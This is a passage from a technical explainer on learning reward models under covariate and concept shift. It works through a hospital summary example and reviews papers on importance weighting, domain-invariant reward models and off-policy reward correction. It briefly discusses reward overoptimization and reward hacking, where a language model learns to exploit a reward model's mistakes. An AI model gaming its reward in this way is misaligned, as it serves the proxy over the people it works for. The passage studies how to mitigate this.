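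S3G also trained on more data than the oracle. In the obstacle task, the oracle had 250 samples, while S3G had 250 labelled and 300 unlabelled ones. In the reacher task, the oracle had 300 and S3G had 1,100 in total. Some of S3G's lead may come from this extra data. The oracle's success rate on the obstacle task was 36%, well below the labelled-only policy's 65%, which shows that success rates here depend heavily on how well training went. A high success rate for S3G is therefore weak evidence that its learned reward matches the true one, because a reward can be good for training a policy and still be a poor measure of the policy's performance.

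These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. They were run in simulation, mostly with policy networks that had two hidden layers of 40 units, and the results for the three tasks in the table are averages over three random seeds. They support the modest conclusion that practice without rewards can help an agent pursue an unchanged goal in harder conditions.

### What S3G would do if the reward had changed

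Suppose the hospital ran S3G in version 2 of the example, leaving the ward out of the input. Each summary is a one-step trajectory. Multiplying the approval rates by 10, so that reward outweighs entropy, gives rewards on the adult wards of 9 for a brief summary and 5 for a detailed one. The trained policy then writes a brief summary with probability σ(9 − 5) = 0.98.

S3G saves these summaries as demonstrations and fits a reward that explains them. Since brief summaries are about 55 times as common as detailed ones, the learned reward puts them log 55 ≈ 4 points ahead, the same gap as on the adult wards. The new policy then learns to write brief summaries 98% of the time on the children's ward. This raises mean approval there from 0.58 to 0.89 in version 1 but lowers it from 0.78 to 0.31 in version 2.

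The demonstrations, the unlabelled summaries, the learned reward and the likelihood are the same in both versions, so the hospital would see training converge normally in each. No method could detect the difference from this data, as a later section proves.

More unlabelled practice would make things worse, because S3G lowers the reward of behaviour that differs from the demonstrations. In version 2, that behaviour includes the detailed summaries that the children's doctors want. The same could happen with a robot if the designer wanted it to stop in front of tall obstacles instead of going round them. A policy trained only on labelled experience would sometimes fail to get round them, but S3G would train the robot to get round them more reliably.

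S3G may still infer the wrong reward even when the true reward stays the same. For example, demonstrations from CoinRun's training levels would fit "reach the end" just as well as "reach the coin".

### What newer methods assume

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) applies similar ideas to language models. Its method, DIAL, trains a reward model using preference labels from one domain, such as English, and only unlabelled text from another, such as Korean. A language model turns each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. A component called the critic learns to tell the two domains' embeddings apart, while the language model learns to make this harder. Another component turns the embeddings into rewards and learns from the labelled comparisons using the Bradley–Terry loss. If the embeddings of good Korean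 answers end up near those of good English ones, the reward should carry over to Korean.

Wu and Choudhury give a bound on the error in the new domain:

new error ≤ old error + (K/2) × W,

where K limits how steeply the reward model can change and W is the Wasserstein distance, the total distance over which optimal transport moves probability from one domain to the other. Both errors measure disagreement with the same true reward f. In version 2 without the ward in the input, no such f exists. Adding the ward restores it, but the inequality can then fail, because f would give opposite rankings to nearly identical texts that differ only in the name of the ward.

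DIAL raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1% when transferring from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese, and from 67.1% to 70.3% when transferring from formal text to ordinary internet posts. The researchers made the foreign-language data by machine-translating Reddit posts, so each pair of answers kept its original preference label. This makes the translated data a good test of covariate shift, but it can't show whether Korean readers would prefer the same answers as the English-speaking Reddit users.

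Another experiment tested transfer from scoring fragments of student essays to scoring whole essays. The rank correlation with human scores rose only from 0.508 to 0.556, while a reward model trained on labelled whole essays reached 0.855. Wu and Choudhury suggest that the two tasks differ too much for the embeddings to align well. The graders may also have judged whole essays by a different standard, and one couldn't tell from unlabelled essays which explanation is right.

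Matching the domains can also make the reward model worse when no verdict has changed. In version 1 of the hospital example, 80% of the adult summaries and 20% of the children's summaries are brief. If the embeddings of brief and detailed summaries are a distance d apart, then W = 0.6d, which falls to zero only if both kinds have the same embedding. The reward model could then no longer distinguish them. The labelled comparisons counteract this, but the matching term still moves the model towards a worse reward, even though the old one was right. Wu and Choudhury describe a related failure in a game of picking the odd one out. A model has learned to pick the vegetable from among fruits and must now pick the fruit from among vegetables. It might match old fruits with new vegetables or simply learn "not fruit".

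DIAL may be most useful when the reward model causes the shift in the responses it scores. Wu and Choudhury used a task where the system had to decide whether to answer or refuse a possibly harmful question. They adapted the reward model to the latest responses after each round of reinforcement learning, and the system improved faster than with a fixed reward model. The right answer to each question stayed the same, so the assumption of a single reward held.

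Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning*, handle missing rewards by scoring cautiously. Their application is deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, in which an implant sends electrical pulses to the brain. The device records brain signals every second but measures the patient's slowness of movement, which determines the reward, only every two minutes. Their method fills in each missing reward with

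estimated reward − z × standard error,

where z sets the degree of caution. It then applies ordinary reinforcement learning to all the data. The labelled data must cover the states and actions that the best policy would visit, and the labelled and unlabelled data together must cover those that any policy would visit.

They tested it on 160 labelled and 19,200 unlabelled observations, simulated with models fitted to one patient's data. The method earned an average total reward of −1,124, where higher is better. Filling in the estimated reward without the caution gave −1,166, and using only the labelled data gave −1,198. Giving every unlabelled observation the lowest possible reward was too cautious and did worst, at −1,205. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) also uses this rule in studying which states are most worth labelling.

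Zhu and colleagues assume that the labelled and unlabelled data follow the same decision process, including the same reward. This is plausible for the implant, because the labels are missing only between measurements of the same patient. The hospital has less reason to assume it, and using cautious reward estimates would not protect it if the reward differed. Suppose it has 1,000 adult labels, 800 for brief summaries and 200 for detailed ones. With z = 1.96, the cautious rewards are 0.9 − 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/800) = 0.88 for brief summaries and 0.5 − 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/200) = 0.43 for detailed ones. In version 2 the true rewards are 0.3 and 0.9. The standard error measures how precisely the hospital knows the adult doctors' approval rates, so more adult labels would make it more confident in the wrong reward.

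Other recent methods let a language model supply the missing labels. *TraPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on maths questions, only some of which come with answers. For the rest, the model answers each question several times and earns a reward for giving its most common answer. Because that answer can be wrong, *TraPO* tracks how often the model's attempts match the correct answer on labelled questions and the most common answer on unlabelled ones. It keeps the unlabelled questions where this rate changes during training in the same way as on the labelled ones. With 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled questions, the model averaged 42.6% on maths benchmarks, compared with 38.3% for the best method using 45,000 unlabelled questions alone. *DecomposeRL* (2026), a system for checking factual claims, also uses its own repeated answers in place of missing expert labels.

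The correct answer to a maths question doesn't depend on where someone asks it, so it is safe to assume a single reward there. Yang and colleagues also suggest using their approach in medicine and finance, where standards can differ between institutions. A model trained on adult summaries would nearly always write brief ones, so the majority would be brief. Its agreement with the majority would probably rise much as it had on the adult wards, and the check would then accept the wrong labels.

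Unlabelled data is safer to use when every environment has some labels. *Multi-environment Invariance Learning with Missing Data* (2026), a statistics paper on prediction, assumes this and that labels are missing purely by chance. If the hospital had labelled a small random sample of summaries from every ward, the labels would have shown that the children's doctors disliked brief ones.

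## Reweighting labels when only the states change

In version 1 of the hospital example, every adult label is right for the children's ward, but the labels come in the wrong proportions. Brief summaries account for 80% of the labels but only 20% of the summaries the children's ward produces. Importance weighting corrects this by giving more weight to the labels for detailed summaries.

### Deriving the weights

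Let ℓ(x, y) be the reward model's loss on input x when the verdict is y, for example the cross-entropy. The hospital wants a low average loss on the children's ward, which is

Σ P_U(x) P(y|x) ℓ(x, y),

summed over all inputs and verdicts. It has no verdicts from that ward, but it can multiply and divide each term by P_L(x):

Σ P_L(x) P(y|x) × [P_U(x) / P_L(x)] × ℓ(x, y).

This is an average over the adult wards, where the hospital has labels, with each label multiplied by the importance weight w(x) = P_U(x)/P_L(x). The derivation assumes that P(y|x) is the same on both wards, because the same factor appears in both lines. It also assumes that P_L(x) is above zero wherever P_U(x) is, because otherwise the weight divides by zero.

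The weights are 0.25 for brief summaries and 4 for detailed ones. Among 1,000 adult labels, the hospital can expect 720 approvals of 800 brief summaries and 100 of 200 detailed ones. The weighted mean approval is (0.25 × 720 + 4 × 100)/1,000 = 0.58, which is the true figure for the children's ward in version 1. Without weights, it would be 0.82.

The hospital can get the weights from the unlabelled summaries by counting how many are brief. Counting fails with real texts because nearly every input is unique. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) note in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* that the weights are generally unknown and that developers must estimate them. Developers commonly do this by training a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If it trains on equal numbers of each, its odds that an input is new are an estimate of the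 weight. With 1,000 summaries from each ward, 200 of the 1,000 brief ones come from the children's ward, so the odds that a brief summary is new are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, as before.

### What weighting costs in precision

After weighting, the 200 detailed summaries carry four-fifths of the total weight, so chance variation in those 200 verdicts matters much more. The effective sample size measures the loss. If every label has the same noise variance σ², the weighted mean has variance σ² Σw²/(Σw)², while the plain mean of m labels has variance σ²/m. The two are equal when

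m = (Σw)² / Σw².

For the hospital, Σw = 1,000 and Σw² = 800 × 0.0625 + 200 × 16 = 3,250, so m is about 308. Put another way, the mean squared weight is 3.25, and 1,000/3.25 ≈ 308. The hospital paid for 1,000 labels and gets the precision of 308. (Verdicts on detailed summaries are noisier than those on brief ones, so this is an approximation.)

The loss grows quickly as the two sets of conditions become more different. If only 1% of the adult summaries were detailed, each of those would have a weight of 80, the mean squared weight would be about 64, and 1,000 labels would be worth about 16. The support condition would still hold, but the hospital would be judging four-fifths of the children's summaries from ten labels.

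*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) uses a more pessimistic rule, which divides the number of labels by the largest weight and gives 1,000/4 = 250. Because the weights average 1, the mean squared weight can never exceed the largest weight, so this rule never gives a higher figure than dividing by the mean squared weight. The largest weight reappears later as a coverage coefficient.

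### When weighting helps

The hospital's reward model doesn't need the weights at all. It gives each kind of summary its own number, so the weighted loss is

0.2 × (average loss on brief summaries) + 0.8 × (average loss on detailed summaries),

and each part depends on a different number. Putting the adult shares of 0.8 and 0.2 back into the formula leaves both minima where they were, at 0.9 and 0.5. This model is well-specified, meaning that its family of functions contains the true reward. Gogolashvili and colleagues attribute the general result to Shimodaira. When a model with a fixed set of parameters is well-specified, ordinary maximum likelihood finds the true function without any weights, given enough data and shared support.

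Weighting can even make a well-specified model's estimates less precise. Suppose doctors approved 70% of summaries of both kinds, and the hospital fitted a single approval rate to all of them. This model would be correct on every ward. The unweighted estimate would use all 1,000 labels equally and have a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. The weighted estimate would be only as precise as one from 308 equally weighted labels, with a standard error of 2.6 points.

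Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a more general version. For a broad class of well-specified models, the extra loss of the unweighted fit in the new conditions shrinks in proportion to

Tr(I_U I_L⁻¹) / n,

where n is the number of labels and the Fisher information matrices I_L and I_U measure how much an average label from each set of conditions reveals about the parameters. No other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For the hospital's two-number model, the trace is the sum of the two weights, 0.25 + 4 = 4.25. It would be 2 without a shift, so the shift roughly doubles the error, and weighting can't win that back.

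When the model is misspecified, however, weighting changes the fit no matter how much data there is. If the hospital fits a single number when the true approval rates are 0.9 and 0.5, the unweighted fit gives 0.82 and the weighted fit gives 0.58. Each is the best single number for one of the wards.

Misspecification can also reverse a ranking. Gogolashvili and colleagues mention fitting a straight line to a curve. For a separate example, suppose doctors like two-page summaries and dislike shorter or longer ones, but the reward model must be linear in the number of pages.

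| Length | True approval | Share of old inputs | Share of new inputs | Weight | Unweighted line | Weighted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 page | 0.5 | 50% | 10% | 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| 2 pages | 0.9 | 40% | 40% | 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 3 pages | 0.5 | 10% | 50% | 5 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

Most of the old labels concern one or two pages, so the unweighted line slopes upwards and ranks three pages above two. This ranking is wrong, and those two lengths make up 90% of the new inputs. The weighted line slopes downwards and ranks them correctly. It misranks one-page summaries, which are rare in the new conditions.

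If the hospital trained an AI on the weighted line, the AI would learn to write one-page summaries, and they would no longer be rare. The line predicts an approval rate of 0.86 for them, but doctors approve only half. Weights are right only for the mix of inputs used to compute them, so a system that changes its own outputs needs new weights as it learns.

Amortila and colleagues show how much misspecification can increase error on the new inputs when the labels aren't weighted, even with unlimited data. Suppose all the new inputs fall in a region that held a quarter of the old ones, so the weight is 4 there and 0 elsewhere. One candidate reward function is wrong by 0.1 everywhere, so its mean squared error is 0.01. Another is exactly right outside the region and wrong by slightly less than 0.2 inside it. Its mean squared error on the old inputs is just under 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01, so an unweighted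 fit picks it. On the new inputs its error is nearly 0.04, almost four times that of the first function. Weighting the labels by 4 and 0 would reverse the choice. Amortila and colleagues also give a method that avoids this amplification without knowing where the new inputs will fall. It compares candidate functions only where they disagree substantially, but it doesn't appear to be computationally practical.

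Researchers disagree about how far this applies to large neural networks. Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are expressive enough to be approximately well-specified. Gogolashvili and colleagues agree that extra capacity makes a model more robust, but they prove that a very flexible model can still converge to different functions depending on the weights, for instance if it produces only smooth functions and the true one has jumps. They also cite an experiment by Byrd and Lipton in which weighting affected a deep classifier early in training but stopped mattering once the network had separated the classes. When a network can fit every label, there is little trade-off between accuracy on one label and accuracy on another, so the weights have little effect.

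### Scores that depend on which outputs were compared

A reward model can be misspecified however large its network is, because some preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, don't fit any set of scores. Munos, Valko and colleagues prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) that in such cases the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores depend on which responses developers sampled.

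They give an example in which each person has a consistent ranking but the group does not. The same example can be adapted to three equally large groups of doctors ranking three versions of a summary, A, B and C. From best to worst, one group ranks them C, A, B, another B, C, A, and the last A, B, C. Then two-thirds of doctors prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

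Munos and colleagues show that the fitted scores reproduce each response's average win rate against the sampled mix, even if they misrepresent individual pairs. Solving for the scores in two different mixes gives:

| Sampled mix | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% A, 10% B, 10% C | 0 | −0.48 | 0.48 |
| 10% A, 80% B, 10% C | 0.48 | 0 | −0.48 |

Version C ranks first when most samples are A, because it usually faces A and beats it. When most samples are B, C usually loses and drops to last place, although no doctor has changed their mind. The first set of scores also implies that σ(0.96) = 72% of doctors prefer C to B, but only a third do.

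This can look like concept shift. Suppose the hospital's AI starts writing more summaries like B, the same doctors compare a fresh batch, and the refitted scores rank the summaries differently. The hospital might conclude that its doctors' preferences have changed. It can check by comparing how often doctors prefer A to B in each batch, and likewise for the other pairs, rather than the fitted scores. If those rates are unchanged, so are the preferences, and reweighting the old comparisons to match the new mix would have produced the new scores without new labels.

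No set of scores can represent all three preferences, so reweighting still wouldn't produce one. Munos and colleagues instead train a model that takes both responses as input and predicts which one people will prefer. If the model fits perfectly, its predictions don't depend on how often each response was sampled, but with limited data they can still depend on it.

### Refitting a reward model as its inputs move

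Importance weighting is natural to try in reinforcement learning because training itself causes the covariate shift. As a language model trains, its responses move away from those of the starting model, which supplied the labelled comparisons. The reward model's scores often keep rising while people's opinion of the responses levels off or falls, a problem called overoptimization.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat overoptimization as covariate shift with a misspecified reward model, and correct for it by reweighting the original comparisons. Write π₁(a|s) for the probability that the starting model gives response a to prompt s, and π(a|s) for the same probability after some training. A comparison of responses a and b gets the weight

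w = [π(a|s) π(b|s)] / [π₁(a|s) π₁(b|s)].

The probability that the judge prefers a to b cancels from this ratio because the method assumes it doesn't change. A language model can compute the probability of any text, so developers who still have the starting model can calculate the weights without estimating them separately.

The method works in stages:

1. Fit a reward model to the comparisons with equal weights.
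2. Train the language model on this reward for a fixed number of samples, 100,000 in the main experiments.
3. Compute the weights for the original comparisons and refit the reward model with them.
4. Continue training the language model on the new reward, then return to step 3.

Step 4 also changes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which developers commonly subtract from the reward to keep a language model close to a reference model. The penalty is β × KL(π‖π_ref), where β sets its strength and the KL divergence is the average of log[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] over responses from π. The divergence is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they become less alike. In standard training, the reference stays the starting model, since the reward model should be most accurate near the responses it learned from. Ackermann and colleagues reason that a refitted reward model should be accurate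 near the current responses, so they move the reference to the current model at each refit.

If the reference model produced the labelled responses, the KL divergence is also the average logarithm of the importance weights over the new responses. For the two wards it would be 0.2 × log 0.25 + 0.8 × log 4 = 0.83. Chatterjee and Diaconis, whose work Ge and colleagues cite, showed that the number of samples required for importance weighting grows roughly as the exponential of this divergence. That exponential is 2.3 for the wards and about 485 million for a language model at a divergence of 20. Comparing two responses at once squares this factor.

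Meeting the support condition guarantees less than it seems to. Ackermann and colleagues point out that a language model gives every possible text a probability above zero, so no weight involves division by zero. But a set of a few hundred thousand comparisons may contain nothing similar to what the trained model now writes, and reweighting those comparisons can't provide labels for the new texts.

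### Results

Ackermann and colleagues first tried the method on a toy problem, where each action is a point on a plane and the reward has many peaks. The reward model was a network with four hidden units, too small to represent the true reward. Standard training soon stalled. Refitting with the full importance weights made the reward model more accurate around the current actions, and after three stages the policy was close to optimal.

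The main experiment trained Pythia, a language model with 1 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. A larger reward model was used in place of human judges, both to label the comparisons and to measure how often the trained model's summary beat a reference summary. Standard training reached a win rate of 62.9% and the new method reached 73.6%, averaged over three random seeds, with standard deviations of 2.7 and 1.7 points. Both used the same comparisons and 300,000 training samples. In further experiments with one seed each, the gains were 9 to 28 points for summarisation on three other language models and about 3 points on a chatbot task.

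Using one fixed judge throughout kept the preferences constant, so this test isolates covariate shift. The result also held when GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial language model, both labelled the comparisons and judged the summaries, with the win rate rising from 57.0% to 70.4%.

### How much the weights contributed

The method clearly beat standard training in these experiments, but it's much less clear that the importance weights were the reason. Raw weights for long texts vary so widely that a handful of comparisons would dominate the fit. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raised each weight to a power η, which makes the estimates more stable but adds some bias. In all the language-model experiments they set η = 0.001, which turns even a weight of 1,000 into about 1.007.

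That exponent removes nearly all of the correction, turning the hospital's weights of 0.25 and 4 into 0.9986 and 1.0014. Detailed summaries would then make up 20.04% of the weighted labels instead of the 80% needed to match the children's ward, and the single-number model would still give 0.82.

The main runs also limited the weights by dividing the new probability by a mixture of 90% old and 10% new probability. This ratio can't exceed 10, so after flattening, the largest possible weight was 10^0.001 = 1.0023. Weights could fall further than they could rise. A comparison got a weight of 0.9 if it had become about 10⁴⁶ times less likely, which is possible for long texts. For two responses of 106 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), each token's probability would have to fall by an average factor of about 1.6. So the weights were nearly uniform, and could do little more than slightly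 discount the comparisons that the current model was least likely to produce.

Ackermann and colleagues tried weight exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 without the mixture, and got win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, against 64.4% for standard training. Every setting helped, but there's no sign that stronger weights helped more, though one might expect them to if the weights were responsible for the gains. Stronger weights also make the fit noisier, which could hide a benefit.

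A further experiment separated some of the method's parts, using a single seed:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard | 59.6% |
| Standard, resetting the optimiser and value network between stages | 60.0% |
| Standard, moving the KL reference between stages | 67.5% |
| Full method, one refit | 68.6% |
| Full method, two refits | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. The remaining 4.2 points are not much larger than the variation between seeds in the main experiment. They also can't be attributed to the weights alone, because no run in the comparison refits the reward model with equal weights. Refitting with any weights may change the reward model's mistakes, and that alone could improve a language model that has learned to exploit the old ones.

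Later work by the same lead author strengthens the case for the KL reference. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) repeatedly moved the reference and never refitted the reward model. On the same summarisation task, the win rate of Pythia 1B rose from 62.2% to 78.1%, compared with 73.6% for the reweighting method. This shows that a gain of this size is possible without reweighting. It doesn't show that reweighting is worse, because the two experiments used different reinforcement learning algorithms and training settings.

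In practice, no weaker fixed penalty matched the results of moving the reference, although in theory the two are equivalent. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal policy is proportional to π_ref(a|s) exp(R(a)/β), where R(a) is the reward for response a. Each move multiplies in another factor of exp(R(a)/β), so after i rounds the ideal policy is the one that a fixed penalty of β/i would have given from the start. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues attribute the difference in results to how training proceeds. Late in each round, the policy settled where small changes in its parameters made little difference to the reward, and the same reward model predicted the judge's preferences more accurately on the responses the policy wrote there. The covariate shift became less harmful because the policy moved to inputs that the reward model could score, without any change to the labels or their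 weights.

Moving the reference isn't a reliable fix either. On a chatbot task with a 3-billion-parameter model, it gave a win rate of 49.2%, compared with 52.8% for an ordinary KL penalty. Anyone considering the reweighting method should therefore run the missing control, which refits the reward model with equal weights and changes nothing else. The full method with two refits took under 11 hours on eight GPUs for Pythia 1B, so the control is practical at that scale. If the control does as well as the full method, developers can leave out the weights.

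## Why reweighting cannot repair a change in what is valued

Importance weights correct the mix of inputs in a labeled dataset. Under concept shift, the labels are wrong as well. A weight that corrects both exists, but to calculate it the hospital would need the correct labels, which it doesn't have.

### What the correct weight contains

Each label is a pair, an input x and a verdict y. To make the adult labels represent the children's ward, the hospital should weight each pair by how much more often it occurs there:

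P_U(x,y) / P_L(x,y) = [P_U(x) / P_L(x)] × [P_U(y|x) / P_L(y|x)].

The input ratio, P_U(x)/P_L(x), is the ordinary importance weight, which the hospital can estimate from unlabelled summaries. The verdict ratio, P_U(y|x)/P_L(y|x), is 1 for every pair under covariate shift, so ordinary weighting leaves it out. In version 2 it is far from 1. For 1,000 adult labels, the full weights are:

| Label | Number | Input ratio | Verdict ratio | Full weight | Weighted number |
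|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief, approved | 720 | 0.25 | 0.3/0.9 = 0.33 | 0.083 | 60 |
| Brief, rejected | 80 | 0.25 | 0.7/0.1 = 7 | 1.75 | 140 |
| Detailed, approved | 100 | 4 | 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 | 7.2 | 720 |
| Detailed, rejected | 100 | 4 | 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 | 0.8 | 80 |

These weights give 60 approvals for 200 brief summaries and 720 for 800 detailed ones, which exactly match the children's doctors' true approval rates of 0.3 and 0.9. But calculating the verdict ratios required those rates, and a hospital that knew them could write down the reward without any labels.

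The same thing happens with comparisons. Ackermann and colleagues derive their weights from the full ratio for a comparison in which response a beat response b:

[P(s) π(a|s) π(b|s) P(a preferred to b|s)] / [P(s) π₁(a|s) π₁(b|s) P(a preferred to b|s)].

The probability of the prompt, P(s), appears above and below the line and cancels. So does the preference probability, but only because the derivation uses the same one in both places. If the judge's preferences differ in the new conditions, an extra factor remains:

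P_U(a preferred to b|s) / P_L(a preferred to b|s) = σ(r_U(a) − r_U(b)) / σ(r_L(a) − r_L(b)),

where r_L and r_U are the judge's scores in the labelled and unlabelled conditions. The correct weight therefore contains r_U, the reward that developers are trying to learn. Take pairs of one brief and one detailed summary of which the doctors approve exactly one. On the adult wards the brief summary wins 90% of these comparisons, but in version 2 it wins only 1 in 22 on the children's ward. An adult comparison won by the brief summary should then count for about 0.05, and one won by the detailed summary for about 9.5. The language model's own probabilities, which supply the rest of the weight, can't supply these factors.

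When weighted by the input ratio alone, the 1,000 labels give a mean approval of 0.58, while the true mean in version 2 is 0.78. Unweighted, they give 0.82, so weighting increases the error from 0.04 to 0.20. The unweighted estimate was close by luck, but the comparison shows that a hospital that doesn't know which kind of shift it faces can't assume reweighting is harmless.

The ranking doesn't improve either, because the approval rates within each kind stay at 0.9 and 0.5. An AI trained on the reweighted reward would still learn to write only brief summaries, which would get 30% approval, while detailed ones would get 90%.

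### What more old labels do

Collecting more adult labels narrows the hospital's estimate around the wrong value. Suppose 80% of its labels are for brief summaries and it calculates a 95% confidence interval for mean approval on the children's ward. With 20 labels, the interval runs from roughly 0.2 to almost 1, which includes the true value of 0.78. With 1,000 labels it runs from 0.52 to 0.64, and with 100,000 from 0.574 to 0.586, so both exclude the true value. The interval allows only for chance variation among the adult doctors' verdicts.

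Extra labels can also make the predictions themselves worse. Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2024), in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, worked out when this happens in ridge regression. This method predicts y by multiplying each feature of the input by a coefficient and adding up the results. It chooses the coefficients b to minimise

(average squared error) + λ‖b‖²,

where ‖b‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients. The penalty λ keeps the coefficients near zero until there is enough data to justify larger ones.

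Let β be the true coefficients in the old conditions and β̃ those in the new ones. With no data, the fitted coefficients are all zero. With unlimited old data, they equal β. If the features are independent and vary equally, the expected squared errors in the new conditions, leaving out noise in y, are

- no data: ‖β̃‖²
- unlimited old data: ‖β − β̃‖² = ‖β‖² − 2β·β̃ + ‖β̃‖².

Unlimited data gives the smaller error only if β·β̃/‖β‖² is more than 1/2. With a single feature, this means the feature must keep more than half its old effect. If it keeps less, ignoring it works better than using its old coefficient. Nguyen and colleagues write the condition as κ cos θ > 1/2, where κ is the length of β̃ divided by the length of β and θ is the angle between them. The amount of label noise doesn't affect the condition.

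They also show how the error changes between these extremes, when many features are learned from a limited number of labels. If λ has the best value for the old conditions, the error moves steadily from its no-data value to its unlimited-data value as labels are added. Below the threshold, every additional batch of old labels therefore increases the error. A larger penalty would limit the increase, but choosing it requires knowing about the change.

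The pattern is less regular when some features vary more than others, because ridge regression learns the high-variance features first. If a strong shift affects only the low-variance features, the error can fall as the first labels arrive and then rise as the model begins to use the features whose effects have changed. If the shift affects only the high-variance features, the error can rise first and fall later.

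The formula also predicted the behaviour of a small transformer, the kind of network used in language models. Nguyen and colleagues trained it to do regression from examples in its input. When the examples followed the old coefficients and the final question followed the new ones, more examples made the answers worse under strong shifts. They found a similar effect in classifiers trained on images of handwritten digits and of clothing. They shuffled some features among the test images so that they no longer predicted the label. When they shuffled most of the features, classifiers trained on more images were less accurate. They created all these shifts artificially, so the experiments can't show how often real reward models fall below the threshold.

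Version 2 falls well below it. The difference in approval between brief and detailed summaries goes from 0.4 on the adult wards to −0.6 on the children's ward, which is −1.5 times its old value. A hospital with no labels that scored every summary 0.5 would be wrong by an average of 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.36 on the children's ward, while the reward fitted to unlimited adult labels is wrong by the whole concept-shift term, 0.44. The constant score would also leave the AI's writing unchanged, so mean approval would stay at 0.78 instead of falling to 0.3.

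### Why no other method can do better with the same data

Versions 1 and 2 produce exactly the same adult labels and unlabelled summaries, so no method that uses only these data can tell the two versions apart, however sophisticated it is.

Let f₁ and f₂ be the true approval rates on the children's ward in versions 1 and 2, and let g be the reward that some method produces. The method receives the same data in both versions, so g is the same in both. For every input,

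|f₁(x) − f₂(x)| ≤ |g(x) − f₁(x)| + |g(x) − f₂(x)|,

because going from f₁ to f₂ by way of g can't be shorter than going directly. Averaged over the summaries on the children's ward, the left side is 0.44. The method's average errors in the two versions must therefore add up to at least 0.44, so in one of them the error is at least 0.22. If the method involves chance, the same holds for its expected errors.

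The reward fitted to the adult labels has an error of 0 in version 1 and 0.44 in version 2. A reward halfway between the two versions' true rewards, 0.6 for brief summaries and 0.7 for detailed ones, has an error of 0.22 in both, so the bound cannot be raised.

An AI trained to maximise the halfway reward would write only detailed summaries rather than a mix, and these earn 0.9 in version 2 but 0.5 in version 1. To limit the loss in both versions, the hospital would have to control the mix directly. If a share b of the summaries are brief, mean approval is 0.5 + 0.4b in version 1 and 0.9 − 0.6b in version 2. With b = 0.4, it is 0.66 in both, which is 0.24 below the best possible result. Any other mix does worse in one of the versions.

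Version 2 is also only one of many possibilities. Dive into Deep Learning gives a more extreme case, in which the photographs stay the same but all cats become dogs and vice versa. If the hospital can't rule out any approval rates for the children's ward, its safest reward is 0.5 for everything, which could be wrong by up to 0.5 on average. The adult reward could be wrong by up to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58.

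The hospital can't use this data to check its reward model either. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, without assumptions about the classifier, one can determine its accuracy in new conditions only if the available information also determines the new P(y|x). Estimating how well an arbitrary model works is therefore as hard as finding the best one. For example, a classifier that predicts approval for every summary is right 58% of the time in version 1 and 78% in version 2, and the hospital's data fit both figures.

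Cautious answers can be reliable without new labels, but they may also be less useful. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, study classifiers that return a set of possible labels and must include the true one at a chosen rate for every class. They construct two cases that match the same old labels and the same new inputs. In one, a certain class occurs only in region B of the input space, and in the other it also occurs in region A. A method without new labels must return the same sets in both cases. To be reliable in both, it has to include the class often enough in region A, which makes the sets larger than necessary if the class never occurs there. The result holds even with unlimited unlabelled inputs and for methods that make random choices. The hospital could be equally cautious by reporting that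 mean approval on the children's ward is between 0.58 and 0.78. That would be true in both versions, but it wouldn't help anyone decide how the AI should write.

### Matching, pseudo-labels and larger models

The bound of 0.22 also applies to methods that train a network to represent old and new inputs alike, since they too use only old labels and unlabelled new inputs. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, show that these methods can fail completely even when the same labelling rule is correct for old and new inputs. In their example, the old inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the new ones between 1 and 2. The correct label is 1 for inputs between −1/2 and 3/2, and 0 otherwise. A network could align the two groups by adding 1 to each old input and subtracting 1 from each new one, which spreads both evenly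 between 0 and 1. The old inputs with label 1 then lie above 1/2, and the new inputs with label 1 lie below it. Old and new inputs at the same point therefore have opposite labels, and any classifier that uses the aligned inputs must get one of them wrong. Its error rates on the two groups always add up to 1, so a classifier that fits the old labels perfectly gets every new input wrong.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound that isolates the problem:

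new error ≤ old error + (difference between input distributions) + (difference between true rewards),

where the last term is the average of |f_L(x) − f_U(x)| over the old inputs or over the new ones, whichever is smaller. In version 2 these averages are 0.56 and 0.44, so the term is 0.44. Matching methods try to reduce the old error and the difference between inputs, which developers can measure without new labels. They have no means of measuring the difference between true rewards, and aligning the inputs may increase it, as in the example.

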